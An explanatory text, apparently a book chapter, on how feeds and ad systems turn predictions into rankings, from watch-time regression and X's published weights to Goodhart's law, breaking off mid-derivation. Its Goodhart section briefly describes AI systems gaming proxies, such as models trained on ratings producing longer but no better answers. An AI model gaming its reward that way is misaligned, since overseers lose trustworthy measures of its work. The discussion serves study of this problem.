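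A model is calibrated if events it gives a probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. If a model halved every predicted click rate, the order of these two advertisements would not change, because both values would fall by half. But pay-per-click advertisers often compete with others who bid a fixed amount per showing. The $2 advertisement, worth 6 cents per showing, should beat a fixed bid of 5 cents. If the model halved its predicted click rate, the advertisement would be valued at 3 cents and lose.

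Calibration isn't enough, because a calibrated model can still fail to distinguish advertisements with different click rates. If the site shows the two advertisements equally often, a model that predicts 2 per cent for both is calibrated, since 2 per cent of all showings lead to a click. But the advertisements would still be valued at 4 and 8 cents in the auction, and the wrong one would win.

A feed that ranks items by a single prediction only needs to put them in the right order. Predictions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 produce the same list as scores of 30, 7 and 2, so the feed's engineers can use a loss that depends only on order. One common type takes a clicked item and an unclicked one and penalises the model unless the clicked item has the higher score. Adding 5 to every score would not change this loss. If the feed adds several predictions together, their scale matters again.

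Hummel and McAfee worked out what an error in the predicted click rate costs in an auction. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click and the true click rate is 2 per cent, so showing the advertisement once is worth 2 cents. If the model predicts 3 per cent, the error changes the result only when the best rival's value is between 2 and 3 cents. If that value is 2.6 cents, the auction loses 0.6 cents by showing the wrong advertisement. If the best rival's value is usually below 2 cents, the error usually costs nothing, because the advertiser would have won anyway.

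When rivals' values are spread evenly, the average cost of an error is proportional to the squared error, so squared loss is exactly right. Under more realistic assumptions, the cost rises quickly for small errors and then levels off, because once a prediction is far too high or low, further error adds little to the cost. Hummel and McAfee simulated auctions with a loss function based on these costs and found that it did better than log loss, though the gain was likely to be small. Lyu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization*, instead train the model on comparisons between advertisements, aiming to choose the most valuable one.

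### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its search and suggestions to increase views. Search rankings depended mainly on a video's hits and likes, according to Tubefilter (2012), a news site about online video. This rewarded videos with enticing titles and thumbnails, even if viewers left after a few seconds.

YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour watch time in March 2012 and did the same for search that October. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post for video makers, the company explained that it now looked for videos that increased viewing on the site, counting both the next video and those watched after it. It took more watching as evidence that viewers were happier, and said it also gave its partners more chances to earn money.

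Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, the company recalled years later in *On YouTube's recommendation system*. Watch time rose. Business Insider reports that the average was four minutes by May 2012, up from one minute a year before, and that as many people as ever were visiting the site. Other changes to the site may have contributed, since a comparison with the previous year isn't an experiment. The rise shows that the site got more of what it had started to optimise, but not that viewers were more satisfied.

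### Weighted logistic regression

Four years later, *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a method for predicting watch time. It adapts logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no events. A logistic regression model calculates a number z from the features and predicts that the odds of the event, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, are e^z. Training adjusts the model to reduce log loss. In YouTube's version, a neural network calculated z.

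During training, Covington and colleagues multiplied the loss for each clicked video by the number of seconds the user watched, and left the loss for each unclicked video unchanged. A click followed by two minutes of watching therefore had 120 times the weight of an unclicked video.

To see what this does, take N similar showings that led to k clicks and a total of T seconds of watching. If the model predicts the same q for all of them, the total weighted loss is

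−T log q − (N − k) log(1 − q)

This has the same form as the log loss above, with T in place of the share of clicks and N − k in place of the share of non-clicks. It is lowest when

odds = q/(1 − q) = T/(N − k)

The average watch time per showing, counting unclicked showings as zero, is T/N. The two formulas differ only in the k clicks missing from the denominator, so they nearly agree if clicks are rare. Suppose there are 100 showings and 5 clicks, each followed by 120 seconds of watching. Then T is 600, and

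learned odds = 600 ÷ 95 = 6.3

true average = 600 ÷ 100 = 6.0 seconds per showing

The odds are about 5 per cent too high, roughly the click rate. In general, they equal the true average divided by 1 − P, where P is the chance of a click. For small P, this is close to multiplying the average by 1 + P. In this example, q is 600/695, or 0.86, even though only 5 per cent of showings led to a click. YouTube therefore ignored q when it ranked videos and used the odds, e^z, to estimate watch time.

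Covington and colleagues compared this with a model that gave clicked and unclicked videos equal weight, and so predicted clicks. They took pairs of videos from the same page, one clicked and one not. If a model gave the unclicked video the higher score, they counted the clicked video's watch time as error. Equal weighting increased this error by 4.1 per cent. But the test measured error in seconds of watch time, so it favoured the model trained on watch time and could not show which model viewers would prefer.

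The method overestimates watch time when clicks are common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post that works through the derivation, simulates a case where users click on half of all showings. The model's estimate is 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3. The error grows with a video's click rate, so it can change the ranking. Suppose users click on one video in 50 of 100 showings and watch for 12 seconds each time, and click on another in 10 of 100 showings and watch for 70 seconds. The true averages are 6 and 7 seconds per showing, but the learned odds are 600/50 = 12 and 700/90 = 7.8. The method would rank the first video higher, bringing back some of the preference for clicks that YouTube wanted to remove.

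On apps such as TikTok, videos start playing by themselves, so the number of unclicked showings, N − k, is zero and the odds have no finite value. Zhan, Pei and colleagues make this point in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) about Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video app where most of them worked. Engineers can still adapt the method by using a rarer event in place of a click, such as watching for longer than a set time.

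### What watch time misses

Watch time depends on how long a video is as well as how much the viewer likes it. Someone who loves a 15-second clip and watches all of it adds 15 seconds, while someone who gives up on a dull ten-minute video after a minute adds 60. In more than 20 billion viewing records from the video app Kuaishou, Zhan and colleagues found that longer videos tended to have longer watch times. Over 11 months, Kuaishou gradually showed more long videos, and Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the app's aim of increasing watch time.

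Viewers also spend some time on videos they don't want, especially when videos play automatically. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) expresses the average watch time of a video as

(chance of interest × time if interested) + (chance of no interest × time if not interested)

Both times depend on the video's length. Suppose interested viewers watch a one-minute video for 50 seconds and others leave after 8, while for a five-minute video the figures are 150 and 20 seconds. If 30 per cent of viewers are interested in the short video and 10 per cent in the long one, the averages are:

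short video: 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 8 = 20.6 seconds

long video: 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 20 = 33 seconds

The long video wins although only a third as many viewers are interested in it, and more than half of its watch time comes from uninterested viewers. A platform that knew the four viewing times could calculate the share of interested viewers. But to measure those times, it would need to know which viewers were interested, and the log doesn't record that.

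Zhan and colleagues account for video length by grouping videos of similar duration. Their model predicts how long a viewing will last relative to others in its group, for example longer than 80 per cent of them. This stops long videos from dominating training. The system then converts the result back into seconds, so a long video can still rank above a short one that viewers like more. Kuaishou adopted the method because it predicted watch time more accurately and increased viewing, so the method's success doesn't show that the app got better at finding what interests people.

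Many of the newer methods also keep watch time as the target but predict it in more detail. A single average can hide large differences. A video that everyone watches for 20 seconds has the same average as one that 90 per cent of viewers leave after 2 seconds and the rest watch for 182. *Tree based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-video Recommendation* (2023) criticises earlier methods for giving a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, and instead makes a series of yes-or-no predictions arranged in a tree. *CREAD* (2024) also divides watch time into ranges, then combines predictions about those ranges into an estimate.

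A simple version of this approach predicts what share of viewers will still be watching at several points. If the shares are 100 per cent at the start, 60 per cent after 10 seconds, 30 per cent after 20 and none after 30, and viewers leave steadily in between, the average watch time is 10 × (0.80 + 0.45 + 0.15) = 14 seconds. The model in the 2025 paper on exponential-Gaussian mixtures predicts a whole curve of possible watch times. An exponential curve can represent the many viewers who leave almost at once, and bell-shaped curves can represent those who stay.

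YouTube added other targets. In its later account, it acknowledges that "not all watchtime is equal" and gives the example of staying up late watching random videos. It asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and calls time spent on videos they rate four or five stars "valued watchtime". An hour of videos that a viewer gives two stars would therefore add to watch time but not to valued watchtime. YouTube has also trained a model to predict the ratings that other viewers would give, and it predicts likes and shares as well.

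## Combining predictions into one ranking score

YouTube now predicts ratings, likes and shares as well as watch time, but it can list its videos in only one order. A system that makes several predictions about each item has to turn them into a single number, the ranking score, and sort by that. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₖ × pₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take some action, such as liking or replying, and each w is a weight that engineers choose. Actions that suggest dislike, such as reporting a post, have negative weights.

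The weights set how much each predicted action counts relative to the others. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, raising the chance of a reply by one percentage point adds as much to the score as raising the chance of a like by ten points. A platform can use its log to check whether a model predicts too many replies, but not to determine how many likes a reply is worth. It therefore chooses its objective both when it picks the actions to predict and when it weights them.

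Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how long a user will look at a post as one of the feed's significant predictions. Meta says it wants people to see content they enjoy and find interesting, and that its models help select the content they are most likely to engage with. People also engage with posts they don't enjoy, so the weight given to each prediction matters a great deal.

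### X's published weights

X, formerly Twitter, added the weights in its ranking score to the public code for its default feed, "For You", on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site. Outside specialists in recommendation systems reviewed the code before its release, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X did not release the systems that use Grok, its AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

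The ranking model makes about sixty predictions for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough by a writer who used an AI tool to read the code. Most are probabilities, such as the chance that the user will repost the post or mute its author, but the model also predicts how many seconds the user will look at the post. In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20, a "not interested" mark about −43 and a report −234. Summaries of the code give different values for some other weights, such as the one for following the author.

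These five weights are enough to compare two invented posts. P is a photograph that many people would like, and Q is an opinion that people would argue about.

| Action | Weight | Chance for P | Adds to P's score | Chance for Q | Adds to Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.0400 | 0.03 | 0.0150 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.03 | 0.1500 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.001 | 0.0200 |
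| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.002 | −0.0860 | 0.003 | −0.1290 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00005 | −0.0117 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 |
| Total | | | 0.012 | | 0.033 |

Q ranks higher, although users are less likely to like it, more likely to mark it "not interested" and twice as likely to report it. Its extra replies add 0.10 to its score, which outweighs these three disadvantages combined.

The result depends heavily on the reply weight. The two posts would tie at a weight of almost exactly 4. At a weight of 3, P would score −0.008 and Q −0.027, so P would rank higher. The engineers could make this change without retraining the model, and its predictions would be just as accurate.

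A prediction error can have the same effect as a change in the weights. If the model predicted only 60 per cent of the true chance of a reply, a weight of 5 would work like a weight of 3, and P would again come first. When a feed adds predictions together, each one therefore needs to be calibrated, or at least wrong by a constant factor that the weights correct for.

### Probabilities, counts and rare actions

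The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will take an action, as X's engineers explain in a comment in the code. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. After X published the weights, some people divided the 234 for a report by the 0.5 for a like and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. In P's score, the chance of a like adds 0.04 and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012, so the chance of a like has more than three times the effect.

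The same post can therefore have different scores for different people. Someone who often replies to political posts may have a 10 per cent chance of replying to Q, while someone who never replies to anything has almost none. Past reports can still affect a post indirectly, since they may become training data for later versions of the model. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that they could also influence moderation, which X handles separately from ranking.

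Rare actions need large weights to have much effect. P has an 8 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance of a copied link. If both actions had a weight of 1, likes would add 80 times as much to P's score as copied links. With X's weights of 0.5 for a like and 20 for a copied link, likes add only twice as much. In their comment, the engineers give typical frequency as one reason the weights differ. Effort may be another, since copying and sending a link takes more work than tapping a heart.

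This makes the list of weights hard to read as a list of priorities. A high weight may mean that X values the action, or only that the action is rare. To see which predictions do most to determine the order, we also need to know how much they vary between posts. Suppose the posts competing for a place in someone's feed have like probabilities between 0.02 and 0.10 and reply probabilities between 0.005 and 0.03. Then:

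difference that likes can make = 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04

difference that replies can make = 5 × 0.025 = 0.125

Replies have ten times the weight of likes but can move a post only about three times as far. If every post had the same chance of a reply, the reply weight would not affect the order.

### What happens after the sum

X's model scores each post separately from the other candidates, so the scores don't account for whether a feed would contain eight posts by the same person. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments that the system makes for such problems after calculating the weighted sum.

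If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the system squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero. These posts rank below all others but keep their order among themselves. The scores also need to stay positive because some later steps lower a score by multiplying it by a number below 1. This would raise a negative score, for example from −0.04 to −0.03 with a multiplier of 0.75.

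The next step can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. Without this step, X might never show some new posts to anyone.

The system then reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent and the fourth about 34 per cent, with a minimum of 25 per cent. These figures fit the formula

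multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × (1/2)ᵏ

where k is the number of the author's posts already counted.

Posts from accounts the user does not follow also lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Suppose the user follows P's author but not Q's. Q's score falls from 0.033 to 0.024, which is still higher than P's 0.012. If Q is also its author's third post in the pool, its score falls to 0.011 and P ranks higher.

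Finally, the system chooses 50 of roughly the top 150 posts, balancing high scores against variety, and sorts them by score. It shows 35, which leaves spares in case the separate visibility rules remove some. X can also reorder posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable posts.

Each of these steps is another choice about what the feed should contain. Removing the discount for strangers, or increasing the one for repeated authors, could change the feed considerably even if the weights stayed the same. Anyone who wants to know what a platform optimises therefore needs to see these rules as well as the weights.

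### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Platforms can revise their weights at any time, as Facebook did in 2018. That January its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021, Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment 30 points. It adjusted these points for how closely the people involved were connected. With those weights, a 1 per cent chance of a significant comment counted as much as a 30 per cent chance of a like.

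Comments are a plausible proxy for meaningful interaction, but people also comment when they are angry. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also warned that some publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it did well in the feed.

In 2017, Facebook began to weight emoji reactions and counted an "angry" reaction five times as much as a like, the Washington Post reported in 2021. Company data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and Facebook cut the weight to zero in September 2020. According to the company's internal account, users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were no less active.

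If that account is right, the "angry" weight had caused harm without increasing activity. But the evidence comes from leaked company documents, and outside researchers could not repeat the tests without access to the feed.

### Twitter's weights from 2023 to 2026

Twitter first published its formula in 2023. In that version, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the tweet's author answered 75 times as much, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

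The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that Twitter soon changed the file. Platforms often adjust such weights. The hobbyist site *Engagement Weight Calculator* uses a later version with a reply weight of 13.5. In its worked example, a 20 per cent chance of a like adds 0.10 to a tweet's score, and a 5 per cent chance of a reply adds 0.675.

| Version | Like | Reply | Reply weight ÷ like weight |
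|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as first published | 0.5 | 27 | 54 |
| 2023, later version | 0.5 | 13.5 | 27 |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

The weight on replies has fallen by more than four-fifths relative to the weight on likes. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 formula had an extra term for replies that the post's author answered, and because X has since replaced the model that makes the predictions. If the new model gives replies higher probabilities than the old one did, their influence has fallen by less than their relative weight in the table.

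The Knight Institute's analysis described the 2023 formula's large penalty on negative feedback as a good thing, because it let people improve their feeds by marking tweets they did not want. The analysis also found no sign that Twitter was then predicting how long people would look at a tweet.

X published new code in May 2026. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* describes a single large neural network that replaced the hundreds of hand-built features in the 2023 system, but the release did not include the numerical weights. Although the neural network did much more of the prediction than before, the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the code still combined predictions for 22 actions in a weighted sum, and engineers tuned how much each one counted.

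X has kept changing the weights since August. By late September it appears to have increased the penalty for "not interested" to about −47.5. This would lower P's score to 0.003 and Q's to 0.019, so Q would still rank higher. P would overtake Q only if the penalty went beyond −63.

### X's boost for mutual followers

On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals (accounts that follow each other). Bier said the algorithm had lacked data on mutuals, so people's replies were full of strangers and the reply section felt like a "battleground", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* pointed out that the code X released in May already contained data on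 mutual followers. X did not explain why this data had not had the intended effect, how strong the boost was or how it would measure success.

The August code revealed that the boost adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making 20, for an original post by a mutual follower. If P came from a mutual follower, its 1 per cent chance of a reply would add 0.20 to its score instead of 0.05, raising the total from 0.012 to 0.162. Q's total would rise by more, from 0.033 to 0.483, because users are three times as likely to reply to it. The boost therefore favours friends' posts over strangers', and among friends' posts it still favours those that people argue about.

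Bier later said that friends' posts had received a "15x boost" (Bonk, 2026, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). In the August code, the boost makes the reply term four times as large, but the effect on the whole score depends on the other terms. P's score rises about thirteenfold because its positive and negative terms nearly cancelled out before the boost.

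X's evidence that the boost worked is thin, and nobody outside X has checked its figures. Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back* reports that the test began on a Friday and that X released the change to everyone late the following Monday. Bier said that replies had risen by 3.15 per cent, original posts by 1.8 per cent and the reach of small accounts by 1.19 per cent. He also told a user that people were sending "double" the average number of posts and replies, which seems inconsistent with a rise of about 3 per cent unless he was comparing different things.

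Even if the results are accurate, a test over one weekend can't show whether the effect lasts once the change stops being new. The main result is also a rise in replies, which the boost rewards. As Digital Trends noted, activity does not show whether a conversation is welcome. X could have checked whether people muted or blocked each other less often, or asked them whether they enjoyed the exchange.

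*X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (Bell, 2026) reports that Bier stepped down on 5 August. On 18 August he wrote that X's reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", or posts meant to provoke anger. This is plausible, because a reply label is 1 whether the reply is an insult or a birthday greeting, so a model trained on such labels will give high scores to posts that start fights. But the claim is unchecked, and Bier had just left the company when he made it. Bonk also reports on an audit that found that X's algorithm prioritises ragebait, though an audit of a whole feed can't show how much of the effect comes from one of sixty predictions. To find that out, X would have to lower the reply weight for a random group of users and compare their feeds with everyone else's.

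### X's work on reading time

Elon Musk, who owns X, has since described two new models, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (October 2026). One is meant to predict more accurately how long someone will look at a post. The other looks for posts that people are likely to read to the end, and affects which posts the system considers at all. Musk did not make clear whether all users had them, and X has not disclosed how much influence the models have.

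In August each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds would count as much as a like predicted with certainty. Such certainty is rare, so much shorter viewing times can still matter. If the code enters viewing time into the sum in plain seconds, ten seconds add 0.04, as much as P's 8 per cent chance of a like.

A better prediction can also gain influence without any change in its weight. Suppose people look at one post for 4 seconds on average and at another for 24. A poor model might predict 12 and 16 seconds, because it can't tell them apart very well and keeps close to the overall average. A good model would predict 4 and 24. The difference in score is then:

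poor model: 0.004 × (16 − 12) = 0.016

good model: 0.004 × (24 − 4) = 0.08

Viewing time now has five times as much effect on the order of these two posts, although its weight is the same. Comparing only the published weights from before and after would not reveal this change.

Musk also said that the time people spend actively using X was reaching new highs almost every day. Nobody has independently verified this, and he did not show that the new models caused it. More viewing would be weak evidence that people liked their feeds better. IBTimes UK points out that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can. A reader might spend a long time on Q for the same reason that many people reply to it.

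### Learning the weights

Engineers don't have to set the weights by hand. If they have one outcome that they trust more than the individual predictions, they can look for the weights that best predict it. Suppose a shop predicts clicks and additions to the cart, and groups past showings by these predictions:

| Group | Chance of a click | Chance of a cart addition | Average sales per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
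| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 50 cents |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 40 cents |

The weights must satisfy 0.10a + 0.02b = 50 and 0.20a + 0.01b = 40, where a is the weight for clicks and b the weight for cart additions. This gives a = 100 and b = 2,000, so a cart addition should count 20 times as much as a click. With many groups and noisy sales, no pair of weights would fit exactly, so the shop would choose the pair with the smallest error. It could also try different weights on random groups of customers and keep the weights that led to the most sales.

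If the weights are learned, engineers don't have to guess how many clicks a cart addition is worth, but they still have to choose the outcome that the weighted score should predict. Sales are an obvious choice for a shop, but a social network has no equally obvious option. If X chose its weights to increase the time people spend on the site, and replies led to longer visits, it could give replies, including arguments, a high weight even if no engineer had decided that arguments were valuable.

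## Why the gap can widen when a proxy is maximised

Whatever weights a platform chooses, its ranking system scores hundreds or thousands of items and shows only the few that score highest. The scores may track the outcome of interest well across all the items but much less well among those few.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed a related problem in monetary policy: statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reports that the psychologist Donald Campbell had noted the problem earlier and independently. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

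Goodhart's law covers several processes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides them into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. An item with a very high score is usually both good and lucky. Suppose a site shows each of 1,000 equally appealing articles to 100 readers, and each reader has a 10 per cent chance of clicking. A typical article gets 10 clicks, but the luckiest gets about 20. If the site promotes that article, its click rate will probably fall back to about 10 per cent.

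Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Suppose a site's articles get between 2 and 8 clicks per 100 showings, and an article with c clicks gets this many finished reads:

c − 0.05c²

Finished reads rise from 1.8 to 4.8 across this range. A straight line through those two points would predict 8.8 finished reads at 16 clicks, but the formula gives only 3.2. This may be because headlines that attract so many clicks lead readers to expect more than the articles contain. Here the site has fitted too simple a curve. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship itself changes at some point, as it might if most clicks above a certain rate came from bots.

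Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the items instead of choosing among them. Editors may put large photographs on important stories, which readers click on more and value more. If the site then adds large photographs to every story, clicks may rise, but the stories are no more important. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which models trained on human ratings may produce longer answers that are no better.

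Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims, such as publishers who write misleading headlines after learning that a feed ranks by clicks. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Every imperfect proxy contains some noise, so Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that the regressional kind is unavoidable. They mean that the proxy will exaggerate how good the selected items are. Those items can still be better than average, and in the simplest case they keep getting better as selection gets stricter.

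### When the outcome keeps rising

Suppose the proxy and the outcome are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, the average outcome rises in a straight line with the proxy, and the scatter around that line is the same everywhere. If we measure both in standard deviations above their means, and their correlation is 0.6, then for an item with a given proxy value:

average outcome = 0.6 × proxy

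The table shows what to expect from the item with the highest proxy value.

| Items compared | Proxy value of the top item | Its average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 |

When the site compares 10,000 items instead of 100, the gap between proxy and outcome grows from about 1.0 to 1.5 standard deviations. The outcome still rises from 1.5 to 2.3, so the site gains by comparing more items.

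The correlation between proxy and outcome is low among the top items, at only about 0.23 within the top 1 per cent by proxy and about 0.17 within the top 0.01 per cent. Because these items have similar proxy values, their outcomes differ mostly for other reasons. A team that looked only at this correlation might wrongly think its proxy had stopped working.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign". They prove that in the jointly normal case, the correlation among top items shrinks towards zero while the outcome rises without limit. The result holds even if the error is related to the outcome, provided the outcome varies more than the error.

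The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that the regressional kind should not count as Goodhart's law, because it is just the error to expect from any imperfect proxy, whereas the law concerns things going unexpectedly wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this kind is the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it by lowering each estimate according to how noisy it is.

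If every item's score is equally noisy, this correction makes expectations more realistic but leaves the order unchanged. It can change the order if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a new article scores 3 on a measure that correlates 0.4 with the outcome, and an older one scores 2.5 on a measure that correlates 0.8. Their expected outcomes are 1.2 and 2.0, so the older article should rank higher.

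### When a few errors are very large

Very large errors are almost impossible when a proxy's errors follow a bell curve, but some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common. The highest-scoring items may then score so highly mainly because of their errors.

Suppose a site has 10,000 articles whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each article's score equals its quality, except that ten randomly chosen articles have a misleading picture that adds 5 to their score.

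| Articles selected by score | Average quality |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.50 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Top 300 | 0.97 |
| Top 100 | 0.95 |
| Top 20 | 0.75 |
| Top 10 | 0.50 |

Stricter selection helps until the site is choosing about 300 articles. Below that number, the ten misleading articles make up a growing share of the selection, and the top ten are no better than ten chosen at random. Across all 10,000 articles, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.88, much higher than the 0.6 in the normal example, where the outcome kept rising. The site therefore can't use the overall correlation to judge how strictly it can safely select.

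El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove general results of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat the proxy as the outcome plus an error, usually assume that the error is unrelated to the outcome, and look at an ever smaller share of top-scoring items. Some of their cases use power laws, which are heavy-tailed distributions in which doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a roughly fixed factor. Exponential distributions have lighter tails than power laws but heavier tails than bell curves.

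| Outcome | Error | What happens as selection gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The outcome keeps rising, but its correlation with the proxy slowly vanishes |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The outcome rises, then levels off |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power law | The outcome rises, then falls back to the average for all items |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The proxy tracks the outcome almost perfectly |
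| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Among the top items, higher scores go with lower outcomes |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors follow a power law, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller share of items than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. With a correlation of 0.9 that is nearly half the items, and with 0.99 it is 14 per cent. This threshold is at best a rough warning, because the harm may not start until the share is much smaller. In one of their examples, where both the outcome and the error follow power laws, the harm appeared only when about one item in four million was selected.

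The outcome can fall further if large errors are more common on bad items. If the ten misleading pictures all belonged to articles with a quality of 0.1, the top ten would average 0.1, far worse than a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in a case like this the average outcome can fall without limit, even if the errors average zero and vary equally at every level of the outcome.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study another case, in which large errors tend to go with low outcomes. As the score that items must reach rises, the average outcome falls towards its minimum and, surprisingly, falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. Doubling the required score cuts the average outcome to about a quarter for one tail and to an eighth for a lighter one. How the errors are related to the outcome can therefore matter as much as how large they get. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the term "strong"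 Goodhart for such falls to the minimum, while El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it whenever higher scores go with lower outcomes among the top items.

In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a recommender repeatedly adjusts its suggestions based on whether a user asks for more or less of something. The user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the designers underestimate this drift when they choose how large the adjustments should be. Across 100,000 settings, the designers' estimate of satisfaction correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. Yet the setting with the highest estimate had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the best possible score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that maximising a proxy can lead to a very bad choice even when the proxy correlates highly with the true goal overall.

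### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail without noise if it omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a content platform whose overall value is the sum of four goods: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the example represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The platform's proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

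Suppose the platform starts with little revenue or engagement quality, and then gradually trades away diversity and well-being to get more of both.

| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement quality, each | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Diversity and well-being, each | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy (revenue + engagement quality) | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Overall value | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the overall value rises to 20 and then falls below its starting value. The last step is particularly wasteful because it adds only 0.14 to the proxy and removes 2 from the omitted goods. The platform has to cut diversity and well-being from 1 to 0 each to raise revenue and engagement quality from 7 to 7.07 each.

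In this example the omitted goods can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted good can fall far enough, the overall value will eventually drop below any level you choose. Their proof assumes that:

- people always prefer more of each good
- the goods compete for limited resources
- the system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be
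- pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

Whether the gap widens depends on whether the proxy and the goal compete for resources. A better spam filter might raise both engagement quality and well-being, and then the platform wouldn't have to trade one for the other.

Even a proxy that includes the right goal can fail if it also rewards a step towards that goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small error of this kind can have severe effects when a system makes a series of decisions. For example, a job-search app might get 100 points when a user finds a job and 5 points for each day a user browses. If a user who finds a job then leaves for 100 days, success earns the app about 1 point a day. Keeping the user browsing would earn five times as much, even though a day of browsing earns only a twentieth as many points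 as a job.

### Users who view more than they want to

Time spent on a platform can also be a poor proxy because people sometimes carry on with things they would rather stop. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to finishing a bowl of crisps at a party. A host who sees the empty bowl might refill it, even though the guest wanted it taken away. In their model, the platform cares only about its users' welfare but makes the same mistake as the host.

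Each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The user views items one at a time, and after each one there is a chance q that the reflective side can still benefit from more. Until that benefit runs out, each item is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive side wants the next item with probability p, and when it does, the user carries on automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". If the user visits, then on average:

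items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

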